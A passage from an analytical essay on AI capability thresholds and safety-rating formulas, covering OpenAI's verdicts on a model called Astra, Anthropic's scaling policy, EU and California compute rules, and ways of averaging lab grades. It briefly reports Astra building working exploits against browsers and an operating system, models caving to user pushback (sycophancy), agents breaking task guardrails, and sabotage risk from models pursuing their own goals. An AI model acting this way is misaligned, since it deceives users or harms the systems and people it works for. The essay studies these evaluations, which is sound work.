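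How OpenAI treats missing answers also matters. Astra's training makes it refuse some questions that could help someone build a weapon, and a refusal doesn't reveal whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound on the model's ability. On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, this raised Astra's score from the equivalent of 38 correct answers to 54. Astra would have reached the threshold of 48 if it could have answered ten of the 16 questions it refused. Without the adjustment, it would have passed only two of the four tests. Stanford's transparency index does the opposite and gives no points to a company that discloses nothing. Both defaults count missing information against the rated party, which seems sensible when that party controls the evidence.

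The thresholds are less precise than their decimals suggest. OpenAI set three of them at roughly the level of an 80th-percentile expert. For TroubleshootingBench it tested only 12 experts, so the 36.4% figure depends heavily on how two or three people did. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests Astra passed may now be too easy to be informative, and is considering retiring them. It adds that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

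Next, OpenAI had to rule out Critical. It gave Astra four tests of biological design, such as predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, and Astra missed the indicative threshold on all of them. The closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, on predicting which variants of a viral shell would package successfully. OpenAI describes its thresholds for the other three as difficult to set, and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A model is Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat *or* if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole production of a regulated or novel threat without human help. The design tests are relevant to the first condition but much less so to the second, because producing a known pathogen doesn't require a new design.

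The evidence was stronger in cybersecurity, but the wording of the condition was more open to dispute. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that version too. Astra also used two previously unreported flaws.

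OpenAI's experts then set Astra to work on real software, supervising it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, though the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

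Does that amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems"? A strict reader could say no. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI nonetheless decided that the model met the Critical threshold. The vague word "many" gave it discretion, and it used that discretion to put itself under stricter requirements. (A Critical label also advertises what a model can do, so the decision wasn't purely a cost.)

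The third verdict seems the most debatable. A model is High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had each taken experienced researchers hours to days. OpenAI places this below its indicative threshold. Its other tests cover tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model, but none measures the effect on researchers' output, which the condition describes.

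This verdict made little practical difference for Astra, though. The framework's guideline for High in self-improvement is a set of security controls, which Astra already needed because of its levels in the other two categories.

### When nobody can rule a level out

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it decided that the model was Critical. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that early results were too strong for it to rule out that level. It required isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

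Treating doubt as a reason for stricter controls makes sense when one possible mistake would do much more harm than the other. If Astra had turned out to be only High, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of work. If it was Critical and OpenAI had waited for proof, a model able to break into well-protected systems would have run under weaker controls in the meantime.

The intermediate finding also affected whether development could continue. The framework's guideline is to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If a model is only forecast to reach Critical, the framework calls for additional safeguards. During August, Astra was officially a model that might be Critical, and some of its training continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on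 August 18 that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, while others had met the new requirements and resumed.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. There was therefore no announced period in which Astra was Critical and its safeguards were inadequate. The precautions may have worked as intended, but the verdict can also depend heavily on the date of a finding, which the company controls.

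Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by then, as the halt clause requires, because it published a summary of its safeguards but kept the full report internal. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18 it announced that it would revise the framework, and two weeks later it released Astra under the existing version. On September 28, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices.

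Anthropic faced similar doubt but responded differently. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy then in force set a threshold called AI R&D-4, defined as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

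So Anthropic also committed to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This trigger is easier to apply, because comparing a new model with an old one is much easier than deciding whether the new one could replace a junior researcher. But the trigger has little to do with danger itself, and it will require reports on some models that pose no particular risk of sabotage.

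### From levels to risk reports

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The original version had been a categorical rule much like OpenAI's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes how the original defined capability levels, required safeguards for each, and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0 introduced a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models together.

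Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Its main chapters cover recommendations for the whole industry, the roadmap, the Risk Reports and governance, while the old safety levels are now in an appendix. The policy therefore relies less on rules of the form "if the model can do X, we must do Y" and more on a published assessment that other people can examine. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. OpenAI's framework gives no outside body a comparable role.

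Version 3 kept some capability thresholds, and one of them shows how hard it is to write an unambiguous condition. Version 3.0 set the AI research threshold at the point where AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. The second is probably much easier to reach, since progress also depends on computing power, which more productive researchers don't automatically get. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the first. Until then, careful readers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

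### Thresholds in law

Legislators in the EU and California have largely let companies set their own capability thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is slightly more specific. In the passage METR quotes, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

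That last requirement affects Astra, which has already reached Critical, the top level of the Preparedness Framework, in cybersecurity. To satisfy the Code, OpenAI would therefore need to add a level above Critical, either in that framework or in the separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to relate its practices to both laws.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a numerical threshold to help decide who has these duties. A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. It may argue in the notification that, exceptionally,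 its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class.

Exceeding the computing threshold of $10^{25}$ is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be in the class, but it determines who has to make the argument. A model above the threshold is included unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise, and a model below it is normally excluded unless the Commission acts. The EU therefore has a rule that is easy to apply in ordinary cases and keeps some discretion for unusual ones.

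It is easy to see why a legislator would want that discretion. By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens uses

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.6 \times 10^{13} = 9.6 \times 10^{24}$$

operations and escapes the presumption. With 17 trillion tokens it uses $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ and falls under it. Nobody would expect the two models to differ noticeably in what they can do.

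SB 53, as enacted in 2025, has a conjunctive rule instead:

$$\text{Large frontier developer} \iff \text{training compute} > 10^{26} \ \text{ and }\ \text{annual revenue} > \$500\text{ million}$$

The compute condition applies to a model the developer has trained or started to train, and compute used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The revenue figure covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies. A start-up with little revenue that trains a model meeting the compute condition is a "frontier developer" with lighter duties, and a company with high revenue that trains only smaller models isn't covered.

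The revenue condition measures how well a company can afford to comply, and has no direct connection with how dangerous its models are. Because it uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing lab could release a very capable model before the heavier duties applied to it. The definition is easy to apply, though, because both facts it depends on should be in the company's own records, and there is no procedure for arguing that a particular model is harmless.

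The same model can also be classified differently under the two laws. A model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations falls under the EU's presumption but is well below California's cutoff. The definitions of harm differ even more. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's "severe harm" starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.

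### Outside verdicts on labs

Outsiders also apply categorical rules to labs, most often to check whether a lab has kept a promise. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publish policies on how they would evaluate and reduce severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted 12 published policies. If publishing a policy is enough to pass, 12 of the 20 companies had fulfilled the commitment and eight had not.

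METR also recorded which of nine common elements each policy contained. It didn't grade the companies, but readers can use its table to see how the verdicts would change with the rule. Six of the policies had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

| Company | Elements present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
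| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment; drawing out full capabilities in tests |
| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; drawing out full capabilities; timing of tests |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; security of model weights; conditions for halting development; drawing out full capabilities |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment; drawing out full capabilities; timing of tests |
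| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment and development; drawing out full capabilities; timing of tests |

A rater who required all nine elements would pass six companies, and one who required only capability thresholds would pass nine. A rater who added a middle category such as "partially fulfilled" could give the same label to all six companies that lack any element, although Amazon lacks one and Cohere lacks five. Some of the policies, including Anthropic's, have changed since METR made the table.

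Marking an element as present also requires a decision about what counts. G42 gets credit for a capability threshold that a model reaches when its capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", a definition so broad that a good search engine arguably meets it. xAI gets credit for numerical thresholds that it "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues graded the same 12 companies' policies on how well they met each criterion, and the highest total was 34%. A policy can therefore get credit for mentioning an element and still score poorly on what it commits the company to do.

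The default matters here too. A tracker that relies on published documents has to treat the eight companies that have published nothing as having broken their promise, even if some have internal policies. That seems fair, since they promised to publish. A signatory that has stopped building frontier models is harder to classify. Marking it "unfulfilled" would group it with companies that build them and have published nothing, so the tracker needs a "not applicable" class and a rule for using it.

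### Precise rules and vague conditions

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a court decides the content of a standard afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Rules are harder to write, because someone has to work out the right number in advance, but they are easier to follow and enforce. They therefore make most sense when similar cases come up often.

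The usual objection to precise rules is that they misjudge borderline cases. Anthropic ran into this problem with its first policy, which required new tests every three months. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round three days late to improve the quality of the tests. This broke the rule, though Anthropic judged that it posed minimal risk. It extended the interval to six months and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Kaplow warned against blaming rules in general for such cases, because a more detailed rule can allow for them. A three-month interval with a week's grace would have excused the three-day delay and still caught real neglect.

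Vague conditions avoid these accidents by giving discretion to whoever applies them. According to Microsoft's policy, as quoted by METR, the company uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the science is immature. For example, someone at Microsoft has to decide whether a model gives an expert "meaningful uplift" in developing a novel weapon, which makes it High on the company's scale, or only "some assistance" with a known one, which makes it Medium.

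Most of the industry has this problem. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies define a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept, in terms of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. All 12 companies scored below 25%. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition in numbers or words. OpenAI's framework, for example, quantifies how bad a severe harm is but gives no probability for "sufficiently minimize". Two people could therefore agree that a model's safeguards leave a 1% chance of thousands of deaths and still disagree about whether OpenAI may release it.

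Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated risk tolerance ends up defining acceptable risk through the safeguards it happens to choose. Outsiders then have nothing to compare the safeguards with, and can't easily tell whether the company has become more willing to take risks.

Kaplow's argument gives companies a reasonable defence. A leading lab releases a handful of frontier models a year, and each raises new problems, so fixing every number in advance could waste effort on situations that never arise. Deciding which companies a law covers is more repetitive, and the EU and California did choose numbers for that. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer also argued in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003) that the two grow more alike in practice, because people who apply rules tend to add exceptions and people who apply standards tend to develop their own rules.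 OpenAI did both with its biology threshold when it turned "meaningful" help for a novice into four tests with percentages, then left the final decision to a holistic judgement.

But the case for standards assumes that someone independent applies them, just as someone other than the driver decides whether a speed was excessive. Under the company frameworks, the company writes the condition, chooses the tests, sets the indicative thresholds and gives the verdict, often when a product is waiting for release. OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that a company can use this freedom cautiously, but an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the framework's text. If OpenAI had decided that a browser and an operating system weren't "many" systems, the wording would not have proved it wrong.

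## When strong areas offset weak ones

How far Lab A's strong areas can make up for its weak security depends on the formula that combines the scores. With $n$ equally weighted areas, a rater could use any of these:

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n}$$

$$\text{geometric mean} = \sqrt[n]{x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n}$$

$$\text{minimum} = \min(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

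| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A (90, 35, 85) | 70 | 64.5 | 35 |
| Lab B (65, 55, 60) | 60 | 59.9 | 55 |

The arithmetic mean counts a point the same in every area, whether the scores are high or low. If Lab A loses five points on security, it can restore its total by gaining five on testing. Its security score could fall to 5 before Lab B matched its total.

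In the geometric mean, scores offset each other by proportion rather than by points, so a lab that halves its score in one area has to double its score in another to keep the same mean. At Lab A's current scores, one point of security offsets about 2.6 points of testing (90 divided by 35), and this ratio rises as security falls. Lab B takes the lead once Lab A's security drops below about 28. A zero in any area makes the mean zero.

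The minimum allows no exchange at all, so Lab A's result is simply its 35 for security.

The geometric mean also requires a scale with a meaningful zero point. If a rater subtracted 20 points from both labs' security scores, their arithmetic means would fall equally and Lab A would stay ahead, but Lab B would overtake it on the geometric mean. This would matter for a test like AA-Briefcase, where Artificial Analysis set zero at an Elo rating of 500. If the index used a geometric mean, that choice would determine which models scored zero on the entire index.

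### The safety grades, combined differently

The Future of Life Institute averages its six domain scores. The other two formulas give very different results for the same companies. The geometric means here use the published letter grades and count an F as zero.

| Company | Published average | Geometric mean | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.45 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.05 | D+ |
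| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.87 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0 | F |

The average hides some serious failures. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI, and Meta's overall D+ includes an F in that domain. Reviewers called the companies' efforts there "entirely inadequate".

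But the minimum discards a lot of information. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 on the average but ties with it on the minimum. Meta has one F and Mistral has five, yet their minimums are the same. Existential safety is the lowest grade, or tied for lowest, at all nine companies. A minimum rule would therefore reproduce the grades for that one area, and 33 of the index's 37 indicators would have no effect on the result.

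A rater who cares most about the worst area can improve on this by breaking ties on the second-lowest grade, then the third-lowest, and so on. Anthropic would then rank ahead of OpenAI, because its second-lowest grade is a C+ and OpenAI's is a C. The full ranking would match the published one, except that Alibaba Cloud, with two Fs, would move ahead of Z.ai, with three.

The zeros in the geometric mean also arise partly because an F is counted as zero, although it covers every score below 0.7, including xAI's overall score of 0.65. Meta's letters add up to 6.3 grade points, while its published average implies a total of about 7.9. If the institute rounds down, Meta's F probably stands for a score well above zero. If that score were 0.5 and the other letters were taken at face value, Meta's geometric mean would be about 1.05. With a score of 0.01 it would be 0.54, and with a score of zero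 it would be zero. The geometric mean is therefore most sensitive to differences at the bottom of the scale, where letter grades give the least information.

### The dispute over a score for general intelligence

A similar argument arose over how to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It gave a weight of 10% to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence.

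| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

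GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which lowered its total by only ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of "amnesia". They recommend reporting the full profile of scores along with the total. Their formula still treats the abilities as interchangeable, though, which doesn't fit well with the engine comparison.

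Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights. A slow system can still learn and reason, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on experience, so the two failures shouldn't cost the same. Reynolds proposed weights based on how central each ability is to intelligence, and gave an illustrative set with 14% for reasoning, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed. Applied to the table above, these weights would *raise* GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, and having no memory would cost seven points instead of ten. Different weights might penalise the gap more, but as long as the formula is an average, other abilities can still make up for it. (Reynolds also proposed separate tests of whether a system retains what it has learned, which address the memory problem more directly.)

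Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changed the formula instead, using a family of means with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. $M_p$ approaches the geometric mean as $p$ nears 0, equals the harmonic mean at $-1$, and approaches the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity. Fourati considered the minimum impractical because the score changes only when the weakest ability improves, and the harmonic mean too punitive for uneven systems. Fourati therefore proposed averaging $M_p$ over all $p$ from $-1$ to 1.

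| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range of $p$ | 7% | 24% |

(GPT-5's 58% is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give.)

GPT-5's 16% depends heavily on the number used to replace a zero. Its true geometric mean would be zero, because it has a zero for memory storage. To avoid this, Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth. Replacing GPT-5's zero with 1% would have given about 39%. No test could distinguish a memory score of one millionth from a score of 1%, so the geometric mean gives little information about a system with a zero beyond the fact that it has one.

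Fourati also argued that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because a percentage on a puzzle test doesn't measure the same thing as a percentage of human ability, and scores on a harder or easier set of puzzles would have been closer to the result of a different formula.

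Averages can also hide failures within a single ability. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning combined full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's mental states with half marks for induction and zero for adapting to feedback. When Fourati recalculated the reasoning score as a geometric mean with the original weights, it fell from 70% to 19%. A strict formula applied to the ten ability scores therefore still lets strengths offset weaknesses within each ability.

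GPT-4 and GPT-5 are now well behind the leading models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The later proposals avoid a single total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties and publishing its percentile on each. The paper considers a system to have significant weaknesses if it falls below the human median on any one of them. Being above the median on all ten is a much stricter standard than matching a typical person. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fail.

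A rule can also allow a limited number of failures. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with a range of proposed tests after Nvidia's chief executive announced that AGI had arrived. One test, from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, consists of ten very different tasks, and success on at least eight would count as strong evidence of generality. A system can fail any two tasks, however badly, and still reach that threshold, but high scores on the other seven can't make up for a third failure.

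### Strict formulas in a current benchmark

Some benchmarks already use a mean that penalizes low scores. *PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) rated 42 small models that answer questions about images. It scored them on seven measures, including accuracy, counting and resistance to sycophancy (whether a model sticks to a correct answer when the user pushes back), and combined the scores with a harmonic mean so that strength on one measure could not mask weakness on another.

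Google's Gemma-3-4B kept its correct answers under pressure only 1.1% of the time. The arithmetic mean of its seven scores is about 0.38, but its harmonic mean is 0.065, the lowest of all 42. The harmonic mean for this model depends almost entirely on its sycophancy score. Doubling that score from 1.1% to 2.2% would raise the harmonic mean to about 0.11, while raising its accuracy on the basic questions from 52.5% to 100% would barely change it.

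That may be what a buyer wants to know, if users are likely to push back. But Park and Kim chose the harmonic mean partly because its results correlate less with plain accuracy (0.79, against 0.87 for the arithmetic mean), so it gives readers more information that an ordinary test wouldn't. The lower correlation doesn't establish that sycophancy matters enough to give a model a low overall score.

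### Gates, and averages of gated scores

A gate is more selective than a strict mean because the rater decides which failures can't be offset. Three of the nine evaluations in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index have a gate of some kind.

AutomationBench-AA tests models on 657 office workflows. Each task has objectives the model must achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. A model's score for a task is the percentage of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke any guardrail. In FrontierCode 2.0, a change to a software project gets zero if it fails any "blocking" check. GDP.pdf is stricter, as an answer counts only if it satisfies every criterion. It has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. If errors were independent, a model that met each criterion 95% of the time would pass only about half the tasks,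 and one that met each 99% of the time would pass 88%.

All-or-nothing grading can change the order of models as well as the size of the gaps. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports results both as a mean score and as a score for complete answers:

| Model | Mean score | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |
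| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

The two Claude models swap places, although the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini grows from 3 points to more than 14, presumably because Gemini's mistakes are spread across more of its answers. This should matter to someone who wants to use the answers as they are, though perhaps not much to someone who checks and corrects every answer anyway.

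These gates apply within a single task. Artificial Analysis then averages the task scores, so high scores on some tasks can offset broken guardrails on others. Suppose one model completes every objective but breaks a guardrail on 10% of the tasks, while another never breaks a guardrail and completes 90% of the objectives on each task. Both score 90% on AutomationBench-AA, but a company giving one of them access to its customer records would probably strongly prefer the second.

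The effect is even weaker in the full index, where AutomationBench-AA has a weight of 5%. If a model that had completed every task perfectly started breaking guardrails on a tenth of them, its index score would fall by half a point. An improvement of 3.3 percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0 would offset that loss.

To keep strong areas from offsetting weak ones in the final result, a rater has to apply the gate to that result. For example, the Future of Life Institute could cap the overall grade at D for any company with an F in any domain. In the Summer 2026 results, this would lower only Meta's overall grade, from D+ to D, because the other companies with an F already score below D.

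### Sorting with vetoes

Decision theorists have worked out formal methods that fall between an average and a pass-everything rule. One of the best known is ELECTRE TRI, a family of methods that sorts cases into ordered classes by comparing each case with a profile. A profile is a set of reference scores that marks the lower boundary of a class. *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2020) describes and analyses these methods.

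In a simple version, a case $x$ is good enough for the class with profile $b$ if it meets two conditions:

$$\sum_{i:\,x_i \ge b_i} w_i \ \ge\ \lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_i - x_i \le v_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

The first condition is a weighted vote, in which the weights $w_i$ of the areas where the case reaches the profile must add up to at least $\lambda$. The second is a veto, which applies if the case falls short of the profile by more than $v_i$ in any area.

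Suppose a rater sets the profile for "acceptable" at 50 in each area, weights the areas equally, requires a 60% majority and applies a veto to scores more than 20 points below the profile.

| | Testing | Security | Disclosure | Average | Votes in favour | Veto | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 90 | 35 | 85 | 70 | 67% | No | Acceptable |
| Lab A with worse security | 90 | 25 | 85 | 66.7 | 67% | Yes | Unacceptable |
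| Lab B | 65 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 100% | No | Acceptable |
| Lab C | 100 | 45 | 45 | 63.3 | 33% | No | Unacceptable |

Lab A passes under this method, although it would fail a rule requiring 50 in every area. A lab can pass with a security score of 35 but not with one of 25. Lab C fails even though its average is higher than Lab B's, because its perfect testing score counts as only one vote.

The rater could add a "strong" class with a profile of 75. Lab A reaches 75 in two areas, enough for a majority, but its security score is 40 points short, so the veto keeps it in the "acceptable" class.

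Under the sharp veto at 20 points, a security score of 30 passes and 29 fails, which is the usual problem with thresholds. The fuller version softens this by letting a bad score count gradually against the case before it becomes an outright veto. In an example from Bouyssou and colleagues, the scores run from 0 to 10, the profile is (8, 7, 5), the required majority is 60%, and a score within one point of the profile counts as reaching it. A case with scores of (7, 6, 2) has two thirds of the votes and gets in. A case with (7, 6, 1.5) has the same votes, but the stronger objection on the third criterion reduces its support from 67% to 50%, so it fails. The full veto would apply only at four points below the profile. The final class still changes at a particular score, but that score now depends on how much support the case has on the other criteria.

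People who choose these numbers tend to misunderstand what they mean. In an average, the weights set how much a gain in one area makes up for a loss in another, but in ELECTRE TRI a weight is the number of votes an area gets, and changing it may have no effect. If the weights were 40%, 30% and 30% instead of equal, any two areas would still make a majority and no single area would, so every lab in the table would keep its class. For this reason Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, advises against asking decision-makers how important each criterion is, and recommends showing them cases, asking which class each belongs in, and working out the rule from their answers. A rater might ask a panel, for instance, whether a lab with good testing and disclosure but poor security is acceptable. Ersek Uyanık found that the main obstacle in practice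 is the number and difficulty of the questions.

### When compensation is the right choice

Even safety ratings can benefit from letting strong areas offset weak ones. Many decisions involve real trade-offs, and a rule that doesn't allow them can give worse results than an average. In the Intelligence Index, for example, factual knowledge has twice the weight of not making up answers, so a gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets a rise of two points in the hallucination rate. A reader may disagree with those weights, but a gate that failed any model that ever made something up would presumably fail all of them, so it wouldn't help a buyer choose between them.

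Measurement error is another reason for caution about minimum rules and gates. Suppose a lab's true level is 60 in each of six areas, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of the six scores will usually be within about four points of 60, because the errors partly cancel out. The lowest score will be about 47 on average, so a minimum rule would make the lab look about 13 points worse than it is. Measuring more areas would make the gap larger. Gates have the same problem. If each of ten gates has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a good lab, the lab has a 40% chance of failing at least one.

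Test conditions can affect a score more than random error does. AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. Under a rule requiring at least 80%, the same model would have passed or failed depending on the software around it. In an average of nine equally weighted tests, the difference would have changed the result by about four points, which is still a lot but less serious than a reversed verdict.

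Some conditions are too minor to be gates even when a rater can measure them perfectly. The Future of Life Institute's ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Each is defensible as a small part of a grade, but if either were a gate, a company with excellent safeguards could fail for not answering the survey or not endorsing the statement. Companies would also have a reason to put effort into passing the gate instead of into something more useful.

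Raters should decide whether to allow compensation mostly by whether the things measured can substitute for each other. For example, SaferAI accepts a third party's model evaluations in place of the company's own, and either can reveal a dangerous capability. But Lab A's excellent disclosure can't substitute for security, because it would not stop someone who steals a model's weights from running the model without the company's monitoring and training away its refusals. This is a good reason for a gate on security, if the rater can measure security well enough to trust the result.

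## The value judgements in weights and thresholds

A rater that lets strong areas offset weak ones has to decide how much a point in one area is worth in another. In a weighted average, the weights determine this. If security has a weight of 40% and disclosure 20%, one point of security is worth two points of disclosure. In general, a gain of one point in area $i$ makes up for a loss of $w_i/w_j$ points in area $j$.

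Most people instead read a weight as a measure of how important an area is. In *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Kovacic lists both meanings and warns that no weighting scheme suits every index. The two meanings can lead to different weights. A rater who thinks security is twice as important as disclosure might choose 40% and 20%. But with those weights, a lab's overall score stays the same if its security score falls from 60 to 20 and its disclosure score rises from 20 to 100. A rater who would not accept that trade needs different weights, or a gate, even if the judgement about importance was right.

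The rate of exchange between components also depends on their scales, as it did with the Elo ratings in the Artificial Analysis index, so a rater can change that rate without changing the nominal weights.

### Nominal and effective weights

Statisticians had this problem with indices of countries and universities long before anyone rated AI labs, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a standard manual for building such indices. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, tested whether the weights in six of them matched the variables' real influence. They measured influence with the correlation ratio,

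$$\eta_i^2 = \frac{\text{Var}\big(E[S \mid x_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(S)}$$

which is the share of the variation in the final score $S$ that indicator $i$ accounts for by itself. The nominal weights hardly ever matched. Often the developers could not have produced the influence they had declared with any set of non-negative weights, because the variables were too correlated with one another.

The simplest mismatch between stated and effective weights occurs when every model gets the same score on a component. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) had seven AI models run a simulated online clothes shop. Their composite gives 70% to business results, 20% to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% to continuity, the share of working periods that the model attended. All seven models scored 1.000 on continuity, so its effective weight is zero. Business results account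 for 87% of the 0.313-point gap between the first and last models, and reliability accounts for the other 13%.

Continuity can still be a useful indicator. In a separate experiment, the team trained a small Qwen model that often ran out of turns before the end. Its continuity rose from 0.52 to 0.74, which accounted for about 9% of its total improvement. An indicator's effective weight therefore depends on the group of models being scored.

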